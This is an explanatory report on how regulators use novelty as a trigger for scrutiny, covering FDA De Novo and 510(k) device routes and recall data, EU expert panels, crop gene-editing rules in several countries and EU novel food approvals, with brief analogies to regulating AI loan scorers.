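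Apple supported its De Novo request with a study of 602 people at five sites. Three cardiologists independently classified the recordings, and the study compared the algorithm's results with those from a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram. The goals were to detect at least 90% of atrial fibrillation cases and to clear at least 92% of people without it. The FDA granted the request after 28 days and created a new class II type for such software.

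Other companies could then use Apple's app as a predicate. Aboy and colleagues count five later clearances that relied on it, three for Apple itself and one each for Samsung and Fitbit. None of these products had to start in class III, but the special controls still required clinical testing of the algorithm. The FDA had replaced a rule about newness with one about performance, which applies to later products as well as the first.

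The same has happened with software that more clearly counts as AI. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* lists tools that look for lesions during a colonoscopy and tools that help radiologists diagnose cancer. Only the first product of each type needs a De Novo request. For the first AI tool in digital pathology, the FDA defined the type broadly, as software that points out clinically important areas of an image, so many later products could fit it.

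The first company pays for evidence that its competitors can partly reuse, which may discourage it from going first. But Aboy and colleagues warn that a first company with an unusually large data set could persuade the FDA to demand the same standard of everybody else, or tie the standard to technology it has patented. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it let the first developer of a new capability propose the tests.

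### Requests, refusals and delays

The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives the outcome of recent requests as of 30 June 2026:

| Fiscal year of request | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Received | 96 | 78 | 68 |
| Accepted for review | 83 | 72 | 62 |
| Granted | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Declined | 18 | 18 | 7 |
| Withdrawn or deleted | 28 | 25 | 15 |
| Still pending | 0 | 0 | 12 |
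| Average days to a final outcome | 270 | 248 | 278 |

The FDA granted 66 (43%) of the 155 requests that it accepted from 2023 and 2024. It declined 36, and companies either abandoned the other 53 or failed to answer the agency's questions in time.

Supporters of the automatic rule can point to the 36 requests that the FDA refused, since screening let it refuse them without proving that the devices were dangerous. Because the FDA didn't have to prove danger, the refusals don't show how many of the devices would have hurt anyone.

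The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide, and the agency's own target is 150. The agency stops counting while it waits for the company, and this waiting makes up about half of the total time. The wound pump took 400 days from request to decision. Aboy and colleagues found an average of 338 days over the route's whole history, compared with 150 for a 510(k) and 399 for premarket approval. On average, a new device of moderate risk has therefore waited almost as long as a high-risk one, and more than twice as long as a competing device whose maker could name a predicate.

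Nobody has reliably estimated what this delay costs. The FDA's economic analysis, *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process; Final Rule* (2021), estimates that the regulation, which sets the rules for getting a device out of class III, costs industry about $90,000 a year. That figure covers only the time managers need to learn about the regulation, including reading its 26,000 words. It doesn't include the cost of being put in class III. The agency expected some devices to reach patients sooner but had no data to estimate what that was worth.

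### Why every success is low or moderate risk

Every device that succeeds on the De Novo route ends up in class I or II, because the FDA can grant a request only by placing the device in one of those two classes. The 100% share is therefore not evidence that new devices are hardly ever high-risk or that the automatic rule is nearly always wrong.

Suppose companies develop 100 new types of device, 60 of them low or moderate risk and 40 high risk. The makers of 50 of the safer types and 5 of the riskier ones ask for a lower class. The FDA grants 40 of the requests for safer types and none for the riskier ones. All 40 reclassified types are then in class I or II, even though two in five of the new types are high risk. All the reclassified types could still be in class I or II if 90 of the 100 new types were high risk.

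Makers of plainly dangerous devices usually apply for premarket approval instead of using the De Novo route, and the FDA does not publish its withdrawal orders. Other new products are missing from the De Novo figures because their makers found a predicate or gave up before applying. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's device centre authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, several times the number of De Novo requests it grants in a typical year.

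To find out how often the automatic rule is wrong, researchers would need a sample of all new device types, including abandoned ones. They would also need reviewers who could rate each device's risk without knowing its regulatory route. The De Novo records do show that, in hundreds of cases, the FDA itself concluded that the highest class was unnecessary.

### The reward for looking old

A rule that penalises newness gives companies a reason to hide it. A company that finds a predicate avoids both class III and the De Novo delay, so it gains by describing even a very different product as a variation on an old one. Aboy and colleagues cite a digital cough detector that the FDA cleared by comparing it with a medical tape recorder.

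Repeated comparisons can carry a product a long way from anything that anyone tested in patients. In an invented example, the first device of a type misses 5% of cases. Each successor may miss up to 10% more than the device before it, a difference too small for reviewers to treat as important. After ten generations, the miss rate could be

5% × 1.1^10 ≈ 13%

Each device looked acceptable when compared with its immediate predecessor, but the tenth successor misses more than twice as many cases as the original. Also comparing each device with the original would reveal the drift. The EU's Code of Practice for AI models limits such chains by normally requiring the reference model to have had its own full assessment.

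Comparisons can also miss the part of a device that has changed. According to Aboy and colleagues, FDA reviewers concentrate on features such as materials, energy use and general principles of operation. So a device with familiar hardware may pass even if its algorithm is entirely new. Aboy and colleagues recommend that reviewers also compare algorithms and the data used to train them. A reviewer of a loan scorer would make a similar mistake by accepting the language model as equivalent to the old formula because both take in an application and produce a score.

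In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended phasing out the 510(k) route. The FDA still uses it for nearly 3,000 devices a year.

### What recalls show

If the comparison route let dangerous devices through, devices cleared that way might have more recalls than those with full premarket approval. Several early studies reported this, and one put the difference at 11.5 times. Dubin and colleagues argue that those studies had serious flaws. Most looked only at recalled devices, without adjusting for the much larger number of 510(k) devices on sale or for how long each had been on the market.

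Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017 and found the opposite:

| | 510(k) devices | Devices with premarket approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a recall of the most serious kind within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Devices that need premarket approval are mostly high-risk to begin with, and the FDA watches them more closely after sale, so the comparison doesn't show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. It also can't isolate the effect of novelty, because a pacemaker needs premarket approval whether its design is new or familiar. A better test would compare the first device of each De Novo type with the later devices that used it as a predicate, over the same length of time on the market.

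*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) studied 950 AI-enabled devices, nearly all cleared through the 510(k) route. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

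Part of that difference may come from AI devices being newer, since a product cleared two years ago can't yet have a recall in its fifth year. Lee and colleagues also report a measure that allows for this, the share of devices with no recall after one, three and five years. By those figures, about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year. The rate then fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

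The first year was therefore the riskiest, even though the law had treated almost all of these devices as equivalent to older ones. Some of the decline probably came from faulty products dropping out early. A regulator still has good reason to monitor an AI device closely in its first year, whether or not it counts as a new type.

Missing clinical evidence may be a better warning sign than newness. In the same study, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the kind of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found a weaker link in a similar set of 903 devices. It estimated a 39% higher rate of recall, with an interval from 16% lower to 252% higher. Both studies estimated more recalls among devices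 without clinical validation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The strongest predictor in Lee and colleagues' study was whether the manufacturer was publicly traded, which multiplied the odds by 5.9. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

### How the EU screens for novelty

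In the EU, a medical device's class depends mainly on its purpose and inherent risks. Novelty matters at a later stage, and only for some devices already in the higher classes. Notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, must send their assessment of the clinical evidence to an independent expert panel if the device is a class III implant, such as a pacemaker, or a class IIb device that delivers or removes medicines, such as an infusion pump.

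The panel first decides whether the case needs its opinion. According to the EMA's *High-risk medical devices*, from the European Medicines Agency, it considers three criteria:

- The device or the procedure is new and could have a major clinical or health impact.
- There are scientifically valid health concerns about this type of device.
- Serious incidents with this type of device have risen significantly.

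The first criterion considers novelty together with its possible consequences. The European Commission's 2020 guidance for the panels, published in Polish as *Wytyczne Komisji dla paneli ekspertów w dziedzinie wyrobów medycznych*, likewise assesses novelty jointly with clinical or health impact. A pacemaker that stimulates the heart in an untried way could pass this test, but a new colour alone would not be enough. The other two criteria allow the panel to examine a familiar type of device whose record has become worrying, which the American default rule doesn't do.

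The screening takes 21 days and an opinion another 39, far less than a typical De Novo review. The notified body doesn't have to follow the opinion, but it must fully justify any departure from it, according to the European Commission's *Expert decision and opinion*. The device's class stays the same throughout, but if the experts find the evidence weak, the body may have to narrow the device's permitted use, shorten how long its certificate is valid or ask for further studies after sale.

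The Commission initially expected only 10% to 20% of the files to need an opinion, according to Citeline's *Expert Panel Review Likely For Just 10% To 20% Of Files Submitted*. Early on, Citeline's *Four Months And Ticking* counted three published opinions on devices, followed by four months with none. Three opinions are too few to judge whether the screening picks the right cases, and the count leaves out the files that the panels let pass without an opinion.

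### When novelty earns support

The EU has since given novelty a second role. In December 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, endorsed *Guidance on Breakthrough Devices (BtX) under Regulations 2017/745 & 2017/746* (2025), which isn't legally binding. Eglovitch (2025), in *MDCG provides guidance on qualifying breakthrough devices*, describes the guidance's aim as a streamlined path to market. The EMA was running a pilot by the spring of 2026.

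A breakthrough device must be highly novel in its technology, its clinical procedure or its use. EMA slides on the guidance add the criterion that it should bring a significant benefit to patients with a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It can do this by improving on existing treatments or by meeting a need that no treatment meets.

The same new implant could therefore receive extra scrutiny from one procedure and extra help from another. The two can work together, because early advice may tell a company which studies the experts will want to see. But a regulator eager to speed up a promising device may accept too little evidence before sale. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-9* notes that the manufacturer must still meet the ordinary legal requirements and have a plan for closing any gaps in the evidence, partly after the device is on the market. The plan protects patients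 only if somebody checks that the company carries it out, and restricts the device if the later results are bad.

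## Genetically modified and gene-edited crops

Governments that regulate modified crops disagree about what should count as new. The EU regulates mainly by the process a breeder used. The United States has said since 1986 that it regulates by the properties of the product. Canada asks whether the plant has a new trait, however the breeder produced it. Breeders can give a plant the same trait in several ways, so crops show what happens when the main hazard stays the same and only the novelty of the method changes.

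### Laboratory rules that relaxed

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In 1974, leading researchers called for a pause on the most worrying experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume the work safely.

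The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines for its grantees in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned a few kinds of experiment.

These levels worked as provisional tiers, which NIH lowered as evidence accumulated. In a test published in 1979, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH had begun to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment.

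NIH could relax the rules because it didn't need a new law to change them, and because researchers had tested the specific danger that people feared. But NIH was also funding the research it regulated, so it had a reason to be lenient. The evidence concerned bacteria in laboratories, so it is of little use for judging plants that reproduce outdoors.

### One trait, three methods

Herbicide tolerance lets a farmer spray a whole field and kill the weeds but not the crop. Some herbicides work by blocking an enzyme that plants need to grow. In oilseed rape, changing a single DNA letter in the gene for that enzyme can stop the herbicide from working. A breeder could produce a tolerant plant in three ways:

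- **Mutation breeding:** Expose seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals, which cause many random mutations, then spray the resulting plants and keep the survivors.
- **Gene editing:** Use a tool such as CRISPR to change the chosen letter.
- **Gene transfer:** Insert a gene for tolerance from another species.

The three plants would not be identical. The first may carry many unrelated mutations, the second may have edits in unintended places, and the third has foreign DNA. But if they tolerate the same herbicide equally well, they pose much the same risk of encouraging farmers to overuse it. The law still treats them very differently:

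| Rules | Mutation breeding | Gene editing | Gene transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, until July 2028 | Exempt | Full authorisation | Full authorisation |
| EU, from July 2028 | Exempt | Authorisation, with more flexible data requirements | Full authorisation |
| England | Ordinary seed rules | Simplified route | Full authorisation |
| US Department of Agriculture | No special review | Review if the method involves a plant pest | Review if the method involves a plant pest |
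| Canada | Review if the trait is new | Review if the trait is new | Review if the trait is new |

Only Canada treats the three plants alike. The table leaves out the herbicide itself, which regulators in all these places have to approve separately.

### The "long safety record"

The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) requires a risk assessment before anyone releases or sells one. But it exempts organisms produced by mutagenesis, which means causing mutations without inserting foreign DNA. In 2015, a French farmers' union and eight associations sued to ban herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape produced by mutagenesis. They argued that the exemption no longer suited newer methods of mutagenesis. The French government replied that the alleged risks came from how farmers grew the crop, not from the plant's properties.

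In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018, Case C-528/16), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that all mutagenesis produces GMOs, but that the exemption covers only techniques with conventional uses and "a long safety record". Gene editing had mostly developed after 2001, so edited plants needed full authorisation.

The judges reasoned that the risks of the new techniques might prove similar to those of gene transfer, because directly changing a plant's DNA could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and the new techniques could produce varieties much faster and in greater numbers. They also noted that the effects of a release might be irreversible.

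The speed of gene editing is some reason for concern, because more varieties mean more chances of harm. But speed doesn't make any particular edited plant more dangerous than its mutation-bred equivalent. Herbicide tolerance doesn't distinguish gene editing from mutation breeding well either, because both can produce it.

The safety record was also that of the technique rather than the individual plant, so a new mutation-bred variety could be exempt because of decades of experience with other varieties. The French court that referred the case said that the oldest methods had created no identified risks in that time. But the directive did not require anyone to monitor exempt plants for harm. In a 2004 review, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged mutation breeding more likely than gene transfer to cause unintended genetic changes.

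A second case concerned how much a technique can change before regulators should stop relying on its record. Breeders had exposed whole plants to radiation or chemicals, and later began treating cells in a dish the same way. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023) reports that the newer version kept the exemption. A modified technique loses the exemption only if the modification is likely to produce genetic changes of a different kind or at a different rate. By similar reasoning, the bank's old loan formula could keep its record if the bank moved it to a new server, but perhaps not if the bank gave it a new kind of data.

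### The EU's new categories

The 2018 ruling was hard to enforce because a laboratory often can't tell an edited plant from one in which the same mutation arose naturally. The EU has replaced part of the old system with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026). According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028.

The regulation covers edited plants and plants with added genes from species they could cross with. Category 1 is for those that could have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the text that negotiators agreed, sets numerical limits for edited plants:

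- A breeder may make up to three changes in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein.
- Each change may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number.
- The plant may have up to 20 changes in total for each set of chromosomes.

Authorities check whether a plant meets the criteria, but they don't assess its risk. Plants that pass are exempt from GMO law, although organic farmers can't use them. The others go into category 2 and need authorisation.

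The limits measure one kind of novelty, which is how far a plant is from what conventional breeding can produce, but they don't measure danger. Changing a single DNA letter could make a plant harmful, and a fourth change in the same gene would move a plant into the stricter category even if that change were harmless.

Legislators partly corrected for this by barring plants from category 1 if their intended traits include herbicide tolerance or the production of a known insecticidal substance. The edited oilseed rape therefore goes into category 2. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) says the herbicide exclusion came from the Parliament.

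According to the agreed text, careless use of such crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a good reason to regulate the trait, but the mutation-bred rape is exempt despite having it. National governments may regulate the rape themselves if they respect EU free-trade rules.

England changed its law earlier, passing the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in 2023 and adding detailed rules for plants in 2025. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) describes the EU's category 1 as similar to the English system. But England does not exclude herbicide-tolerant plants from its simplified route, so the edited rape could use it. Shops in Scotland and Wales may sell precision-bred products, but farmers there may not grow the crops. Nobody can currently sell the products in Northern Ireland.

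### The American principle and the American trigger

The US government's 1986 framework for biotechnology divided regulation among three agencies under existing laws. Its stated principle was to regulate products according to their properties. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) applied the framework in 1987 through a law on plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants. It treated an engineered plant as a possible pest if the developer had used a pest to make it. Most developers had, because they used a bacterium that causes plant tumours to insert genes.

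The trigger for review therefore depended on the process, despite the principle. In 2011, USDA decided that it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass because the developer had inserted the gene without using a plant pest. The same modified grass would have needed a review if the developer had used a plant-pest bacterium to insert the gene.

USDA tried to fix this in 2020 with its SECURE rule, which focused on a plant's traits and how they work. The rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, as well as new versions of plant and trait combinations that the department had already reviewed.

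A federal judge annulled the rule in December 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), USDA had failed to explain why it left weed risk out of the triggers for review, although it had called the existing weed rules inadequate for engineered plants in an earlier proposal. USDA had also failed to explain why it assumed that anything conventional breeding could produce was safe enough, and had not mentioned that the National Academies called this assumption "not scientifically justified" in a 2002 study.

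The judge did not find that edited plants were dangerous, and upheld the exemption for familiar combinations of plant and trait. USDA had justified that exemption by citing 30 years of its own risk assessments. So a regulator could rely on experience to relax a rule, but it had to address the evidence against doing so.

The 2002 study found that genetic engineering creates no new categories of risk compared with conventional breeding. It also concluded that engineering was a justifiable trigger for regulation, because there was no scientific basis for exempting any engineered crop before an initial review. These conclusions, which people often treat as opposites, both fit a policy of using novelty to trigger scrutiny better than one of using it to raise the risk tier.

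The annulment restored the pre-2020 rules. *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, from APHIS, the USDA agency in charge, says that earlier decisions under SECURE remain valid. Under the restored rules, a developer who wants a regulated plant released from the rules must show that it poses no plant-pest risk. According to APHIS slides, this takes a separate petition for each "transformation event", meaning each insertion of DNA into a plant. A developer who inserts a familiar gene at a new place in the same crop's genome therefore needs a new petition.

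USDA has proposed changing this with a rule that would exempt products it has already reviewed, as well as plants and microbes that the Environmental Protection Agency also regulates, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), USDA goes further and asks whether it should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all. It says that decades of reviews have revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants.

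### Canada's new traits

Canada reviews "plants with novel traits". A trait counts as novel if cultivated plants of that species in Canada don't already have it and it could affect the environment. In 1995, Canadian regulators reviewed a herbicide-tolerant canola that a company had developed by using chemicals to cause mutations. The EU would have exempted such a plant from its GMO rules.

This trigger combines novelty with a possible effect, much as the EU's medical expert panels do. In lending, a process trigger would apply to the bank's new scorer because it uses a language model. A trait trigger would apply because the scorer reads bank statements, so it would also cover a conventional program that reads them.

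The weakness is that someone has to decide when a familiar trait becomes a new one. Breeders routinely produce slightly hardier or higher-yielding plants, and some complained that they couldn't tell which needed a review. Health Canada issued clearer guidance on foods in 2022, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency issued clearer guidance on the environmental rules in 2023. Most edited plants without foreign DNA no longer need a review, but plants with new herbicide tolerance that farmers could use commercially still do.

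### What the safety record can rule out

The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the most thorough review of the evidence, found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than foods from conventional ones. The committee drew on chemical analyses, animal-feeding studies and the health of livestock before and after engineered feed became common. It also compared disease trends in the US and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with trends in western Europe, where people had eaten much less of them. The comparison showed no pattern linking the crops to cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease or food allergies.

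These comparisons could detect a large effect but not a small one. Suppose a disease affects 500 in every 100,000 people a year, and a food raises that to 501. In a country of 330 million people, the food would cause 3,300 extra cases a year. National statistics would show a rise of only 0.2%, too small to distinguish from the effects of changes in diet, age and diagnosis. Many of the animal studies were also small and lasted about 90 days. The committee acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

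The record is also narrow. Most of the engineered crops farmers have grown are maize, soybeans, cotton and canola with herbicide tolerance, insect resistance or both. Decades of experience with those traits provide good evidence about another insect-resistant maize, but much weaker evidence about a plant engineered to make a drug.

The committee recommended that regulators decide which crops to test based on the novelty of the plant's characteristics, the potential hazard and people's exposure to it, rather than on the breeding process. The same criteria would apply to conventional and engineered crops.

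### Costs, delay and large firms

Two surveys for CropLife International, an industry association, estimated what it costs to bring an engineered trait to market:

| | Traits introduced 2008–2012 | Traits introduced 2017–2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total cost | $136 million | $115 million |
| Regulatory costs | $35 million | $43 million |
| Time from discovery to market | 13 years | 16.5 years |

The figures come from a few large companies with an interest in lighter regulation. They also cover approvals in several countries, so they don't show the cost of any one government's rules. Still, regulatory costs rose between the surveys, although regulators had more experience with such crops by then.

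As with Huber's pesticides, costs on this scale favour large markets. If a company earns an extra $10 a hectare from a trait for ten years, it needs farmers to plant the trait on 400,000 hectares a year to recover $40 million in regulatory costs. American farmers plant more than 30 million hectares of maize, but only about 20,000 hectares of strawberries.

Bayer and Corteva sold about 72% of American maize seed and 66% of soybean seed in 2018–2020, according to USDA economists. High regulatory costs probably contributed to this concentration, but so did patents, research costs and mergers. Some evidence for the role of regulation comes from Argentina, which decides case by case whether an edited plant counts as a GMO. A 2020 study by Argentine regulators found that small firms and public institutions accounted for a much larger share of edited products than of engineered crops. But many of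 the edited products were at an early stage, and some may never reach farmers.

### The dispute over substantial equivalence

Critics of light regulation have long objected to how regulators judge the safety of modified foods. In 1993, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, proposed "substantial equivalence" as a guide. Assessors compare the new food's characteristics, including its nutrients and known toxins, with those of its conventional counterpart, and focus further tests on the differences.

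Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer criticized the concept of substantial equivalence in *Beyond 'Substantial Equivalence'* (*Nature*, 1999). They called it pseudo-scientific because nobody had defined how similar two foods had to be, and because a food's chemical composition doesn't reliably predict its effects on people. They thought it gave companies an excuse to avoid toxicological tests. Defenders replied that the comparison was the start of an assessment and didn't replace tests of new proteins.

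The critics were right that a comparison can find only the differences an assessor measures, and comparisons with predicate devices have the same problem. But conventional foods get even less scrutiny. In 1970, American growers withdrew the Lenape, a conventionally bred potato, after tests found high levels of natural toxins. Comparing its composition with other potatoes' before release would have revealed the problem.

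### Resistant weeds and escaping genes

The best-documented environmental problem with herbicide-tolerant crops is the spread of resistant weeds. Suppose one weed in a million resists a herbicide, and spraying kills 99% of the others each season. The ratio of resistant to ordinary weeds rises from about 1 to 1,000,000 to 1 to 10,000 after one season, 1 to 100 after two and 1 to 1 after three. Resistance spreads more slowly in real fields, because old seeds survive in the soil and farmers also control weeds in other ways. The calculation is the same whether the crop's tolerance came from genetic modification, gene editing or conventional breeding.

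American farmers began planting soybeans engineered to tolerate the herbicide glyphosate in 1996. In 2000, scientists found glyphosate-resistant horseweed in Delaware fields of these soybeans. Weeds resistant to other herbicides had appeared by 1970, long before engineered crops. In a 2016 review, the National Academies called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem and attributed them to heavy reliance on a single herbicide.

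Genes can also escape from a field. Glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass, meant for golf courses, spread from trial plots in Oregon, and researchers found that its pollen had fertilised other grasses up to 21 kilometres away. In 2006, traces of an unapproved engineered rice turned up in American rice exports, and some countries stopped buying them. Bayer later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. USDA found the engineered rice safe, so the damage was mainly commercial. Part of the damage arose because importing countries had special rules for engineered rice that would not have applied to a mutation-bred variety with the same herbicide tolerance.

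### Which harms would a novelty trigger have caught?

A regulatory trigger can prevent harm only if the review that follows would find the problem in time. The clearest success of testing new traits before sale came in the 1990s, after Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil-nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed. Tests showed that the new protein could cause reactions in people allergic to Brazil nuts, and the company dropped the project.

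| Problem | Process trigger | New-trait trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil-nut allergen in soybeans | Yes | Yes |
| Toxins in the Lenape potato | No, because the breeding was conventional | Only if someone measured the toxins |
| Resistant weeds | Only for crops made by the regulated process | For the first crop, but not for years of overuse |
| Escaped bentgrass | Yes, but containment failed | Yes, but containment would still have had to work |

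Resistant weeds are the hardest case for either trigger. The danger grew after the crop became familiar, as farmers sprayed the same herbicide over larger areas year after year. Regulators reviewing the first herbicide-tolerant soybean could have predicted this, but preventing it would have required years of monitoring as well as limits on spraying.

Some people object to modified crops for reasons other than danger. They may dislike the process, the companies' patents or having no say in the matter. Under the new EU rules, seed from category 1 plants needs a label, but food made from those plants doesn't. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) quotes a complaint that the European Parliament "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders" in its final vote. A higher risk tier would give shoppers a choice only if it also required a label, and a government can require a label without calling the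 food dangerous.

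## Novel foods and nanomaterials

A law that adds duties for new products needs a written test of newness. European food law uses a cutoff date, and most rules on nanomaterials use size. Regulators have applied both long enough to show which products such tests wrongly cover and which they miss.

### A date in May 1997

In the EU, a food is novel if people did not eat it "to a significant degree" there before 15 May 1997, when the first novel food law took effect. It must also fit one of ten categories, such as foods from plants, insects or cell cultures, or foods consisting of engineered nanomaterials. Nobody may sell a novel food without authorisation.

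The definition, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2013)894*, applies regardless of when each country joined the EU. A food that Poles ate widely in 1997 is therefore not novel, although Poland joined seven years later. The law sets no numerical threshold for "significant degree". To show that its food is not novel, a company needs evidence such as sales records from before 1997, which get harder to find every year.

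Under recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2015), a new production process makes a food novel only if it significantly changes the food in a way that affects its nutritional value, how the body metabolizes it or its level of unwanted substances. Milk treated with ultraviolet light counts as novel, but bread from a new kind of oven probably doesn't. Canada's rule for crops similarly combines novelty with a possible effect.

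The 1997 cutoff date has nothing to do with harm. Doctors had reported allergic reactions to kiwi fruit since 1981, but it does not count as novel because Europeans were already eating plenty of it by 1997.

### How a company gets approval

An ordinary application has five steps:

1. The company sends the European Commission evidence on the food's composition, production, intended uses, toxicity and potential to cause allergies.
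2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has 30 working days to check that the application is complete.
3. EFSA has nine months to assess the food's safety, but it stops the clock whenever it has to ask for more information.
4. The Commission has seven months to put a draft decision to the member states.
5. If they agree, the Commission adds the food to a list of permitted novel foods, with any conditions on its use and labelling.

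This takes up to 17 months without pauses, according to *Analysis of trends and allergenicity risk assessments in novel food approvals* by Yue, Verhoeckx and colleagues (2025). EFSA doesn't judge whether the food delivers its promised benefits. But if the food is meant to replace another, people who switch must not end up worse nourished.

Since 2018, the EU has had a lighter approval route for traditional foods that people elsewhere have eaten safely for at least 25 years. Jukes, a food-law specialist at the University of Reading, traces it to complaints from other countries that the old law blocked foods that were common there. The company notifies the Commission, and EFSA and the member states then have four months to object on safety grounds. If any of them objects, the company has to submit a fuller application. Long use abroad therefore shifts some of the burden to the regulator, who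 needs a safety reason to object.

### Chia seed and cultivated duck

| Question | Chia seed | Duck liver substitute grown from cells |
|---|---|---|
| Did people eat it widely in the EU before 15 May 1997? | No | No |
| Which category does it fit? | Plants | Cell cultures |
| Have people elsewhere eaten it safely for 25 years? | Yes, in Latin America | No |
| Which route would it take today? | Notification | Full application |

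People in Mexico and Central America had eaten chia for centuries when a company applied to sell it in the EU in 2003. The EU then had no simpler approval process for foods with a long history of use elsewhere. The Commission approved chia six years later, at first only in bread and only up to 5% of the product.

Cultivated meat is animal tissue grown from cells in a tank. EFSA's *Novel food* describes the first application for such a product, received in September 2024, for a version of foie gras made from duck cells. By spring 2025, the EU had approved five foods from plant cell cultures and none from animal cells. Cultivated meat would probably not qualify for the lighter route even after 25 years, because that route covers only foods from farming, hunting, fishing and gathering.

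Ordinary foie gras needs no authorisation because people ate it long before 1997. Cultivated foie gras has some hazards of its own, such as residues of the liquid that feeds the cells, and these are a better reason to test it than the fact that people did not eat it before 1997.

### What 25 years of eating can miss

Afonso (2025), the head of EFSA's novel food unit, says in the presentation *Novel foods risk assessment process & challenges* that applicants often rely too heavily on a food's history. A long history is good evidence against quick, obvious harms, because people would have noticed if a fruit made one diner in ten vomit within an hour.

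Slow harms can escape notice for generations. In the 1950s, doctors described a fatal kidney disease in farming villages near the Danube. Researchers did not find strong evidence until the 2000s that the villagers had been eating bread made from flour contaminated with the seeds of a poisonous weed, and by then the villagers had eaten it for far longer than 25 years.

Rare harms are also hard to notice in a small population. Suppose 50,000 people eat a root every day, and over 50 years it causes kidney failure in one of every 1,000 of them. That is one extra case a year. If other causes already produce five cases a year, local doctors would have little reason to suspect the root. If 45 million Europeans started eating it the same way, it would cause 900 cases a year.

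A record of safe use also covers only the people who ate the food and the way they prepared it. Communities that grow bitter cassava soak or ferment it to remove substances that release cyanide, so their experience is not evidence that the cassava is safe for a buyer who skips that step.

Full assessment has gaps too, especially for allergies. Yue and colleagues report that no widely accepted method exists for predicting whether a food will cause a new allergy. Of the 61 new foods that the EU approved from 2018 to 2023, only 13 had applications that included a computer comparison with known allergens. Eleven of those 13 foods contained almost no protein, the component that usually causes food allergies, so most of the comparisons covered the foods least likely to cause an allergy.

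### Approvals, refusals and waiting times

The fullest count of outcomes is by Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues (2025), in *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation*. They work for a consultancy that specialises in food regulation. They examined 292 applications made since January 2018:

| Status on 4 October 2024 | Applications |
|---|---:|
| EFSA still checking completeness | 62 |
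| Safety assessment under way | 107 |
| Safety assessment finished | 93 |
| Rejected as invalid | 30 |

EFSA had published 91 of the finished opinions, of which 79 (87%) were positive. Of the 12 negative opinions, eight were due to safety concerns, three to inadequate applications, and one to EFSA being unable to identify the food's source.

The 87% success rate overstates how easily applications succeed because it excludes the 30 invalid ones. Most of those were invalid because the company had not registered its studies before starting them, which is required to stop companies from hiding bad results. Counting the 30 as failures lowers the success rate to 65%. Including applications that companies withdrew or EFSA terminated would lower it further, but Le Bloch and colleagues left those out, and there seems to be no published total.

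Applications that reached a published opinion took an average of 2.56 years, and the slowest took more than six. The average could rise as EFSA finishes the older pending cases. Companies were responsible for part of the delay, as they spent nearly half of the assessment period answering EFSA's questions. Yue and colleagues measured the time to final approval and found averages of 35.7 months for new foods and 18.7 months for traditional ones. The lighter route for traditional foods was faster, but only 11 foods were approved through it in six years.

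The eight refusals on safety grounds are some evidence that screening works. They don't show that new foods are more dangerous than old ones, because nobody has run the same assessment on a sample of the foods on sale in 1997.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Under guidance EFSA has applied since February 2025, companies have clearer instructions on what to submit but must provide more evidence. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would let companies get detailed advice from EFSA before they apply. According to the German lobbying statement *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des EU Biotech Act I* (2026), the Act would also cut the delay imposed for registering a study late from six months to three.

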